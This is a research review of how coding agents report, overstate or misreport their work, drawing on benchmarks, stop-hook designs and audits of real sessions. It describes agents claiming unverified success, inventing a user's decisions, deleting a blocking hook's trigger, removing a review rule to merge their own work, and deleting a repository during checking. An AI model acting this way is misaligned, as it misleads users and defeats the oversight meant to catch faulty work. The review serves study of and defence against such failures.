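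The tool also led to some premature handoffs. In ten of 816 runs with a sandbox fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, the agent gave up without delivering a fix. GPT-5.6 Terra gave up in nine of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in one. In all ten, the agent first hit the fault while using its file editor. The same two models first hit the fault there in 14 other runs, but kept working and produced a patch every time. Eight of those patches passed the hidden tests. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% with the tool, but its nine handoffs can account for at most 4.4 points of that drop.

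Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool to hand over only 19.7% of blocked repairs. The researchers then changed the harness to remind the model of the evidence it had already seen and to offer a partly completed handoff report. On 102 new tasks with five blocking faults each, handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. After a handoff, a script removed the fault and the agent continued with its remaining steps, which raised the share of tasks solved from 7.6% to 21.8%. The agent's final claims did not become more reliable. A single AI assistant, Codex, reviewed the records and found unsupported claims of verification in 32 of 510 runs with the changes and 22 of 510 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

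### What the handoff reports leave out

A person who takes over from an agent needs to know what blocked it, what help it requested, when work can resume and how far it got. GPT-5.6 Terra, given only the task and the report, rated 3,149 handoff reports on these four points, all from runs in which a fault blocked the repair. More than 99% fully described the fault, the request and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and verification status. The recipient of such a report would know, for example, to restore write access, but might not know whether the fix was finished or tested.

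The form may be partly responsible, because it has fields for the evidence, the attempted remedies, the requested help and the condition for resuming, but none for progress. The researchers recommend that such forms include fields for saved changes, unfinished work and verification status.

Progress was incomplete in 63% of Kimi K2.5's reports and 13% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Terra rated the reports, including its own. The researchers hid which model had written each one, but they didn't check the ratings against human judgement.

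Ordinary progress reports have a similar gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked a language model 4,799 questions about the state of the work on 37 coding tasks. It answered 92.7% correctly from the full record and 52.0% from the agents' reports. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked, so they could have supplied most of the missing facts. Much of this detail may not matter to a supervisor, but the gap was still 36 points for facts that two other models both judged relevant.

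The reports had often mentioned the missing fact, but without enough detail to be useful. On one Django task, the report mentioned a test with a fake database program, but not that there were two test scripts or what each one checked. When Xu and colleagues had the reports rewritten from the full record at the same total length, accuracy rose by only about eight points, which suggests that short reports can't include everything. They can still include the essentials, and Yang and colleagues recommend naming the conditions the agent checked, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified.

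### Training agents to admit that they are stuck

Developers can also train a model to report a problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes early tests in which Codex often claimed to have completed impossible tasks. OpenAI then trained the model in environments with missing files and other unexpected conditions, penalising reports that didn't match its actions and rewarding it for acknowledging what was missing. After this training, the model correctly said it couldn't complete the task in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15%. OpenAI didn't report whether the trained model also gave up more often on tasks it could have finished.

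Anthropic tested something similar in 2026 by asking its models to summarise coding sessions that contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and in which the original model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 did so far less often. The only Claude model in ImpasseBench is the older Haiku 4.5, so its low scores may not apply to current Claude models.

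### What a script can establish about a report

ImpasseBench scores most endings and reports with fixed rules. A script can reliably check whether the agent set "verified" to false. It can also check whether the report names the fault and cites something from the agent's own record, though it sometimes misses a correct reference because of a detail like a full stop after a file path.

Whether a claim of verification is true is much harder to settle. Agents set "verified" to true in 5,674 runs that had no fault or a lasting one. The researchers found support for 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. The share of contradicted claims, π, could therefore lie almost anywhere:

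$$\frac{17}{5{,}674} \le \pi \le \frac{17 + 5{,}620}{5{,}674},$$

or between 0.3% and 99.35%.

The "verified" field can also misrepresent an honest report. When a required software package was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Terra had nine runs that counted as correct with the basic tools but incorrect with the handoff tool. In those nine, it had tested its fix in isolation or with a stand-in for the package, and eight of its reports disclosed that the package was missing. The script marked all nine as wrong because the field was set to "true", although a user who read those eight reports would have known the limits of the test. The scoring can also be too lenient, since a model that marked everything as unverified would get a perfect score on the test-blocking faults.

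One way around the problem is to design tasks whose correct outcome is known in advance. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses projects that need a package the agent can't obtain, so their tests can't legitimately pass. Any claim of success is therefore false, whatever checks the agent ran, and the agent should instead report that the package is unavailable.

Knowing that a report is false doesn't explain why the agent made it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Agents reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. In all 11, the agent had tried writing to the database and succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. It had relied too much on one passing check, but it had not hidden a fault that it had seen persist.

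## Requiring tests and evidence: prompts, rules files and enforced checks

A user who doesn't want to rely on an agent's judgement can require it to check its work. The simplest way is to ask, either in the prompt or in a configuration file, also called a rules file. The user can ask the agent to include evidence in its report, such as the test output. The harness can also run the tests itself and have the agent keep working if they fail.

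The prompt experiments described so far had mixed results. An instruction to start by probing the original program helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench but did not help its successors. Prompts that changed how many tests agents wrote had no clear effect on how many bugs the agents fixed.

### Asking an agent to reproduce the bug first

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking agents to check first stops them from "fixing" bugs that no longer exist. Their benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fix already in place. The agent gets the original bug report and should leave the program's code unchanged, though it may add tests, comments or documentation.

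Given only the bug report, five models made unwanted changes in 35–65% of the tasks, even though they could run the project's tests and read its history, where the latest entry was the fix. The researchers then tried three other prompts, mainly with two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
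|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it isn't there, make no changes | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug did get them to check more. Sonnet 4.6 reproduced it before editing in 70% of runs with that instruction, compared with 42.5% without it. It recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs instead of 68%. But it changed the code just as often. (A second model classified the transcripts and made a fair number of mistakes, so these figures are rough.)

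The wording probably explains much of this. The third prompt asks the agent to reproduce the bug and "Then fix the issue", with no alternative if it finds no bug. An agent that edits the code anyway is following the instruction literally. With the last prompt, which includes an alternative, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the existing fix about as often (81%) but acted on that knowledge more often.

Other kinds of help had less effect. Adding a correct test for the bug to the project raised the share of correct decisions to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for GPT-5.4 mini. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made no significant difference.

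The last prompt didn't reduce the number of real bugs the agents fixed in the ordinary version of the benchmark, but it made them more likely to leave partly fixed bugs alone. The researchers took 150 tasks and applied a faulty fix by a weaker model, so the agent still had work to do. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the last prompt, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

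Sonnet 4.6 left half-fixed code unchanged slightly more often than fully fixed code, although the two sets of tasks aren't identical. An agent may try the example in the bug report, see it work, and miss the cases that the faulty fix didn't cover. The better prompt seems to have made agents more willing to leave code unchanged, but not much better at judging when they should.

### A rules file that changed what one agent built

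Another weakness of rules files is that a team writes them once, but different agents read them differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode on three-step tasks in small web applications, with 20 tasks for Claude Code and about 12 for each of the others. Each agent worked with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length.

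Dhuri could read the commands from 288 steps by Claude Code and Codex, and in all of them the agent ran the tests before its final message. The rules file didn't cause this, since it contained no instruction to run tests and the agents ran them just as reliably without the file. As in BOBA-Bench, an instruction to run the tests could hardly have made the agents run them more often.

Still, Codex reported a task complete in 11 steps where fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, all of them with the rules file. One rule in the file required an idempotency key, a code that lets the program recognise a repeated request, for any operation a client might retry, such as a payment. Codex applied this rule to operations that the task hadn't mentioned. The program then rejected requests from the hidden tests, which didn't include a key, while Codex's own tests included one and passed.

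Dhuri calls these 11 reports overclaims, but nothing in the transcripts contradicts them. They are closer to silent misses, because the agent misread what the user wanted and wrote tests to match its misreading. The misreading was reasonable, since the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The file also told agents to implement exactly what the task asked, and the other three gave that instruction more weight.

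Codex's average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without a file to 67.7% with the rules file. It scored 100% with the neutral file, so the extra text alone wasn't the problem. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The study is small, with one run per condition, and the 11 reports come from only four applications, where later steps carried over the first mistake. It shows that running the tests every time doesn't protect against a misread rules file, but not how often agents misread them.

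### Testing the version that gets delivered

An agent can also follow an instruction to verify its work and then change the work. In *PhysCodeGym* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), agents recreated short videos of physical events as simulations in the 3D graphics program Blender, which they could start at most 20 times per task. The researchers compared the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code and in Codex, with instructions to verify its work in both.

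In one task, a piece of wood had to roll. The agent in Claude Code used all 20 of its launches on earlier versions, then rewrote the program and never ran the result. The agent in Codex noticed that the wood had stalled, adjusted the contact between the surfaces, and used its twentieth launch to run the final version. The Claude Code program scored 0 and the Codex program scored 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether the right events occurred. A task about pouring wine went much the same way, with scores of 0 for Claude Code and 0.86 for Codex.

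The two agents' overall instructions differed. Codex's standing prompt also told it to run tests proactively, and an added reminder told it to save the last launch for a final check. Shao and colleagues picked these two cases to illustrate a pattern, and across the whole benchmark Codex scored only slightly higher (0.479 against 0.450). Still, the reminder is more useful than a general request to verify, because it specifies which version to test and keeps a launch available for the test.

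### Asking for evidence with the report

A user can ask the agent to show its test results as well as describe them. A sample rules file entry in Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, part of a training course, tells the agent to build the program and run the tests and a style checker before reporting any task complete, and to paste the output. The user can then see which tests ran, but still has to work out what they prove.

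A model can report the facts in a test record correctly and still fail to reach the right verdict. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) had models read records of test runs, report the facts and give a verdict. In one condition, Qwen3 got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses, but only 32 of those 40 also had the right verdict. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to reach a verdict despite having all the facts it needed.

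A second experiment had the opposite problem. All 122 usable responses, from two models, gave the correct verdict, but 27 of them (22%) contained errors that someone reading only the verdicts would have missed. Sixteen misreported facts about the test run, and the other 11 got the facts right but claimed more than the check could support. In the invoicing example, the second kind of error would be like running one test of the tax rounding, correctly reporting that it passed, and concluding that all invoices are now correct. Both experiments repeat a small number of checks many times, so they don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

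Even an accurate report of a real test can mislead. One of Gao's cases is a Django bug in which calling the flush function on a certain output object did nothing. Programs often hold text back and display it in batches, and flushing forces out whatever is waiting.

Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the code so that every write flushed automatically, but it left the flush function broken. The developers' test writes a message, calls flush, writes another message, and checks whether any flush reached the underlying output. The writes had already caused flushes, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record after a write and called flush on its own, nothing happened. The change also made the program crash on outputs that can't be flushed, which it had previously handled.

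Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the function properly and got the same passing result. The test had also failed on the original code, so a failure before the change and a pass after it would not have distinguished the good fix from the bad one. To tell them apart, the user would have needed to know what the test measured.

In another case, pasted output would have exposed a false claim. While fixing another Django bug, Devstral introduced an undefined name into a function that the test runner also uses. The tests crashed before they started, but the agent reported the bug as fixed. When Gao used the original function only for start-up, both tests ran and failed.

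Requiring evidence therefore helps most when an agent reports success without a passing test, and much less when a test passes for the wrong reason.

### How a stop hook works

With both of these methods, the agent still has to remember the instruction and carry it out. A stop hook takes that step away from the agent. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks as commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session, and one of those points is when the agent finishes responding. A hook that runs the project's tests works like this:

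1. The agent sends a message without a tool call, which would normally end the run.
2. The harness runs the hook's script, and the script runs the tests.
3. If the tests pass, the script returns exit code 0 and the run ends.
4. If a test fails, the script returns exit code 2 with a short explanation. The harness passes the explanation to the agent, which goes back to work.
5. When the agent tries to finish again, the script runs again.

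The software developer Almir Sarajčić recommends this arrangement. In *The agent said it ran the checks*, Sarajčić (2026) explains that an instruction to run the full check can fail at several points, because the agent has to remember it, run the right command, read the result correctly and report it accurately. The hook guarantees only that the chosen checks run, not that they are good checks.

A small mistake in the script can remove even that guarantee. According to Anthropic, most hooks that return an error code other than 2 let the action go ahead, unless the user has set them to block on any failure. Many test tools return 1 when a test fails, so a script that passed that code on would probably let the agent finish with failing tests.

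### When the hook lets bad work through

Some agents can't repair the fault however often the hook sends them back. *StateM* (2026), which describes stop hooks for Codex and Claude Code, warns that an agent may repeat an ineffective repair or run out of budget, and recommends limits on retries, time and resources. Claude Code's input to the hook script shows whether the agent is already working because of an earlier block, and Anthropic suggests checking this to prevent an endless run. The harness in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) prompts the agent to verify its work once, then accepts its next attempt to finish.

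All such limits allow a run to end with the problem unsolved, so the user needs to know when that happens. Sarajčić found that Codex can report a completed turn and return exit code 0 after the hook has used up its attempts. The closing message and the exit code both looked like success, and only the hook's own record showed the failure.

A hook can also pass without testing anything. Gao examined a helper script from Superpowers, a set of add-on procedures for coding agents. The script could finish with the message "all tests clean" even if npm, the program that launches the tests, was missing. The finish gate in *Mingbird* (2026) runs a task's tests only if the working folder contains a test file. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a slower failure, in which the code around a check changes until the check still runs but no longer restricts anything. This goes unnoticed, whereas a check that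 rejects good work draws complaints.

Weak tests are probably the most common limit on enforced checks. In BOBA-Bench, a stop hook might have caught some of the silent misses that agents submitted with a test still failing, but it would not have caught those where the project's existing tests passed.

Outdated tests are worse, because a hook requires the agent to pass them. On BOBA-Bench's lkml project, a hook that ran the old tests would have pushed every agent to undo requested changes, the mistake Claude Fable 5 made.

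A hook that stops an agent from finishing until its tests pass also gives the agent a reason to weaken those tests. Anthropic's course suggests a second hook that blocks edits to test files during a fix. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the agent can still change the files with a shell command if that hook watches only the file-editing tools.

Enforcement works best when someone can write down in advance exactly what to forbid. In another part of the rules-file study, Dhuri placed a filter between three agents and a practice web service. It blocked all 11 forbidden requests, which all came from OpenCode. The filter needed only a list of forbidden requests, but there is no equivalent list for checking whether a new feature does what the user wanted.

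Anthropic's developers mostly emphasize the quality of the checks. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Osmani recommends end-to-end tests, which go through a program as a user would, because tests of small pieces can pass while the feature is broken. Agents learn to rerun tests that fail at random instead of fixing the code. When tests are slow, agents run them less often and have more trouble locating a fault.

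This is the vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't measure how much hooks help. Its only figure comes from an internal test of generating structured files, in which a separate grader raised success by at most 10 points.

### What controlled experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have compared the same agent with and without a stop hook that runs the project's tests. An experiment in *Mingbird* switches off the finish gate's test run, but only together with three of the gate's other guards, so it can't isolate the effect of the tests.

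The closest comparison is *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 methods of getting agents to check their work. It used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the second of which is a set of varied command-line tasks. For each kind of method, the table gives the change in the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models, and the range across methods of that kind.

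| Kind of requirement | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the run | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Request to check before finishing | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 |
| Message that completion is rejected | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

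Unlike a stop hook's check, none of the messages sent before agents finished depended on a test result, and this is the main difference between the two. The rejection message went to agents whether their work was correct or faulty, and it still raised the average score. Some of a stop hook's benefit might therefore come from sending the agent back for another try. Testing this would require comparing a hook that runs tests with one that sends the agent back whether or not its work is correct.

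The rejections raised costs by 60–76% on Terminal-Bench and 48–56% on SWE-bench Verified, while review by a separate model added at most 25%. The reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, started with an empty conversation, ran its own checks on the finished work and sent its findings to the agent. In one task, the agent had to find dates in log files. Its search pattern passed the agent's own tests, but the reviewer tried a line where the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent corrected the pattern and passed the task.

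Reviewers did much better here than in BOBA-Bench, where models judged other agents' code barely better than chance. But BOBA-Bench's reviewers had to accept or reject the work, while these could give the agent a failing example to check for itself, so a mistaken complaint would do less damage.

Differences of two or three points between designs mean little with so few tasks. Most of the designs also share one set of baseline runs, and if those runs scored low by chance, those designs would all look better than they are.

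Extra checking sometimes broke work that would otherwise have passed. One Terminal-Bench task was to set up a code repository that publishes a website automatically. Qwen3.7-Max, told to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the site. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but failed the task. Kimi K2.7 Code, told to recheck before finishing, published some test content to the site and left it there.

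The best evidence for a check based on test results still comes from BOBA-Bench's one-line message that outside verification had failed. A developer's stop hook would probably help less, because the message depended on hidden tests written for the requested features, and a developer asking for a new feature usually doesn't have such tests yet.

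## Completion reports in real development sessions

Researchers chose the tasks in most of the experiments so far, often because agents found them hard to finish or check. Results such as OverclaimBench's therefore don't show how often agents mislead developers in ordinary work.

Three studies from 2026 examine real sessions. All three draw on *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers, nearly all of which used Claude models. The studies are therefore not fully independent, although the largest takes only about 28% of its sessions from SWE-chat. The rest of its sessions come from logs that developers published with a tool called SpecStory. The three studies also define false reporting differently, which partly explains why their headline figures differ widely.

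### What developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 extracted candidate episodes, then discarded nearly half in a second pass because the conversation didn't support them. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

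In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Developers objected more often that the agent had broken an explicit instruction (38%) or misread what they wanted (27%). An episode can belong to more than one category.

The 22.58% is a share of objections, not sessions. It equals about 3,640 episodes, so developers objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions, which would be the share if each episode came from a different session.

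In one case, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and code, that it had run checks, that "10/10 tasks" were in place, and that the whole chain of functions was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address, and the program failed because the database had no column for it. All ten items may well have been in the code, but the agent would have found the fault if it had tried adding an address.

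Tang and colleagues couldn't tell from the logs what caused about half of the false reports. In the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% and without prompting in only 3%.

False reports made up a growing share of the objections over time, but they didn't necessarily become more common, because the overall rate of objections fell. The share may also have grown because the sample changed. False reports account for 27% of objections to command-line agents and 20% of objections to agents in code editors, and the later months had more command-line sessions. Within each group, the rise in share is too small to distinguish from chance.

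### Four kinds of false or unsupported claim

Yang and colleagues searched the false reports that Tang's team had found for cases where the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unfounded. They compared each claim with the session record and could classify 339 of them. Several examples involve a pull request (PR), a set of changes submitted for review before being merged into a project.

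| Category | Claims, of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observation | 45 (13%) | An agent reported that the number of pending to-do files had risen from 6 to 14. It had added four, which made ten. |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8%) | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. |
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | An agent had to add a dropdown menu. It changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but the page's other controls for adding and editing entries were still text boxes. |
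| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12%) | An agent explained a missing message by claiming that the program doesn't print it in trial runs. The user had a trial run that printed it. |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories.

Overstated success takes three forms, which occasionally overlap. In 110 claims, part of the required work was missing or a fault remained. In 71, the code didn't work under some condition the agent had promised it would handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

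Most of these agents had done real work, and many had passed tests. Their reports were false where they claimed more than the agents had checked. A user who asked only whether the tests had passed would often have received a true answer.

The proportions may not hold for false claims in general. A user is more likely to notice a button that doesn't work than a wrong explanation of why it works, so overstated success is probably over-represented among the claims users challenged.

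### The cost of following up

Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages (median 3) to resolve one of these problems. The agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) responding and running commands. A few long cases raise both averages. The times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they don't measure how long the user spent investigating.

Part of this effort went into finishing work that the agent had reported as done. In one case, an agent had to update a contributor's pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent eventually discovered that it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, and pushed again to the correct one.

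If the agent had reported honestly, that work would still have been unfinished, but the user wouldn't have had to discover this. Yang and colleagues had no comparison group of unfinished jobs that agents reported honestly, so the 4.3 messages can't be attributed to the false claim alone.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these cases, in 40% of their messages compared with 18% in other sessions. Excluding the message that first challenged the claim, the figure was still 31%. Some of that frustration was probably with the broken software rather than the report.

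### How often reports contain a false claim

Complaints can't show how common false claims are, because users don't check everything. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a random sample of 500 other sessions, took one report from each where possible, and compared every claim they could identify with the session record up to that point. One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful.

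Of the 435 reports that qualified, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two contained one, 43 two, and 57 three or more. When evidence was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved and didn't count it as unfaithful, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

A report with one wrong detail counts the same as a report that is wrong about everything, so the 37% figure looks worse than it is. By my calculation from the published detection rates, about one in five of the individual claims that the researchers could confirm or refute was unfaithful.

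### Checking reports automatically

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report before anyone acts on it. The model receives the complete report and the record of the work that preceded it, but not any later complaint or admission. It picks out the claims that can be checked and compares each one with the record, guided by the four categories. For each claim, it gives a verdict, the relevant evidence and a reason.

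For comparison, the same model received the same material with only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
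| Share of alarms that were right | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The last row is the headline score. F1 combines precision (P, the share of alarms that were right) with recall (R, the share of unfaithful claims caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector's precision of 0.909 and recall of 0.870 give an F1 of 0.889. Its F1 for faithful claims is 0.972, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

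In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy, but the simpler method missed it. FaithDetector can be too strict, however. One agent reported that an installation command had generated a file, as that command normally does. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards.

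These scores are much better than those in BOBA-Bench, where reviewers could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. FaithDetector's task is easier because the evidence against a false claim is often already in the transcript.

The scores may still overstate how well FaithDetector works, because they count alarms only on claims that the researchers had already listed. False alarms about anything else in a report don't lower them. The comparison also can't show whether the four categories helped, because FaithDetector's instructions were more detailed in other ways. Nobody has yet tested whether developers make better decisions when they use it.

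### Why 37% and 2% can both be right

In a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang used Claude Opus 5 to look for "overselling", which means leaving the user with a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. The study covers SWE-chat sessions and Transluce's own use of coding agents.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
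| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The headline figure of about 2% is the rate of severe cases in SWE-chat alone. The rate across both groups is about 1%. The 34.7% figure, which includes milder cases, is the one to compare with Yang's 37%, and the two are close.

Most of the difference between 37% and 2% therefore comes from the threshold for severity. Overselling is severe if it is flagrant, as when an agent invents test results, or if it has serious consequences, as when an untested change goes live. In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time, then saved the choices in a file as the user's decisions.

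In a milder case, the agent added a missing link to a website's menu and published the change. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page. The link may well have been there, and the user could check at a glance. This case counts towards the 34.7% but not the 1.8%.

Zhang's team also tried to avoid wrongly labeling cases as severe. The judge had to call a case not severe when the evidence was unclear, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict.

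The definitions differ in ways that partly cancel out. Zhang's judge considered everything the agent told the user during a session, whereas Yang's team read a single report, so the judge had more chances to find something wrong. But the judge counted only claims that would mislead a reasonable user, and only if the agent could easily have given an accurate account. Yang's team applied neither condition and also counted faulty technical explanations. The close agreement between 34.7% and 37% may be partly coincidental.

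The measured rate of overselling also depends on which sessions are studied. The same judge with the same instructions found overselling about six times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. The tasks, the models or the users' habits could explain the difference, and the study can't separate them. Neither 37% nor 2% is therefore a general rate for coding agents. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling analysis used a single model, Claude Opus 4.6.

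Zhang also measured how often agents weakened a check on their own work without permission, for example by skipping a required review or switching off a test. This happened in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions and was severe in 1.9%. One agent removed the rule that someone must review changes to the main code, merged its own work, and then restored the rule. Another deleted the trigger for a hook that was blocking it, so hooks like those in the previous section are only reliable if the agent can't edit them. One user accounted for nearly half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules for the agent to break.

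### What Anthropic's own audits report

The models in these sessions are several releases old. Most evidence about newer ones comes from system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks. The figures below come from Anthropic's own audits, in which it designed the tests and graded the results.

One of those tests asks a model to summarise a coding session that went wrong. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic chose sessions with clear signs of failure, so these are not rates for ordinary work. Still, such a large drop suggests that current Claude models make fewer false claims in their reports than the SWE-chat studies found.

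The same card also describes problems that this test wouldn't catch. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, Anthropic reviewed 886 real sessions inside the company and found that Mythos 5 had skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and had presented guesses as facts. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a similar list of five examples in which the model fell short of human researchers. Anthropic labelled two of them "Fabrication" and another two "Cheap verification skipped".

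These findings are compatible with the low rate of dishonest summaries. When tests fail during a session, the model only has to mention the failure in its summary, but if it never ran the check, it has no failure to report and can mislead the user without hiding anything.

Claude Mythos 5.1 was less prone than its predecessors to falsely claim, unprompted, that a job was done. But Anthropic found it "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows an application developer's instructions to assert things it knows are false.

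### Which changes arrive without tests

Pull requests leave a public record of whether an agent delivered tests with its code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,387 pull requests in which one of five agents had changed a program's Java or Python code. Of these, 50.4% included no test changes.

Among the Python pull requests without test changes, 40.5% added features, 30.3% fixed bugs and 11.8% were refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Of the Java ones, 37.6% were labelled as documentation, 34.4% fixed bugs and 15.2% added features.

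These figures depend partly on how common each kind of change is. Comparing them with the number of Python pull requests of each kind in the full dataset shows that at least 34% of features, 32% of bug fixes and 52% of refactorings came without test changes. The high figure for refactorings is the least worrying because the project's existing tests should still apply, while a new feature usually has no existing tests.

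The researchers also ran the projects' tests to see which of the agents' new lines the tests executed. The existing tests executed 61.5% of the new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 65% of the Python pull requests they executed none. When agents changed the tests, the share of new lines executed rose in only 36% of Java and 23% of Python pull requests. In some of the Java pull requests without an increase, the existing tests already executed every new line. Most of the Python pull requests without an increase added tests, but those tests didn't execute any more of the agent's new lines.

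Error-handling code was tested the least. Tests did not run 81% of the new lines in Python error-handling blocks or 86% of those in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. An agent that tries a feature with valid input and sees it work could easily leave this code untested.

Maintainers don't seem to insist on tests. They merged 77% of the code changes without test changes and 62% of those with test changes, perhaps because the ones without were smaller. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found similar merge rates for pull requests with and without tests. It also found that agents included tests more often over time.

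Agents aren't clearly worse than people in this respect either. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 18,375 merged Java pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that didn't. About 60% of each group changed test code. For changes of the same size in the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high with an agent. If a developer working alone would change the tests half the time, a developer with an agent would change them about 62% of the time.

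Pull requests involving an agent added new tests more often than human pull requests did, but modified or deleted existing tests less often. That could leave outdated tests in place, like those that misled Claude Fable 5 in BOBA-Bench. However, developers may have written some of the tests in the agent group, and some pull requests counted as human may have involved an agent that left no trace.

An agent that opens a pull request without new tests may still have checked its work by running the existing tests or a temporary script, as agents in BOBA-Bench nearly always did. Only the transcript would show this.

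### Descriptions that don't match the code

An agent usually also writes the description of its pull request, and reviewers rely on it much as a user relies on a completion report. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their changes.

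Neither result contradicts Yang's 37%. Gong's team used an automatic score based on the length of the description, the types of file it mentions and whether its wording suits the kind of task. The score can detect that an agent claimed to have changed tests when it changed none, but not that a feature fails when someone uses it. In a hand-labelled sample, it caught only 55% of the mismatches it was designed to find.

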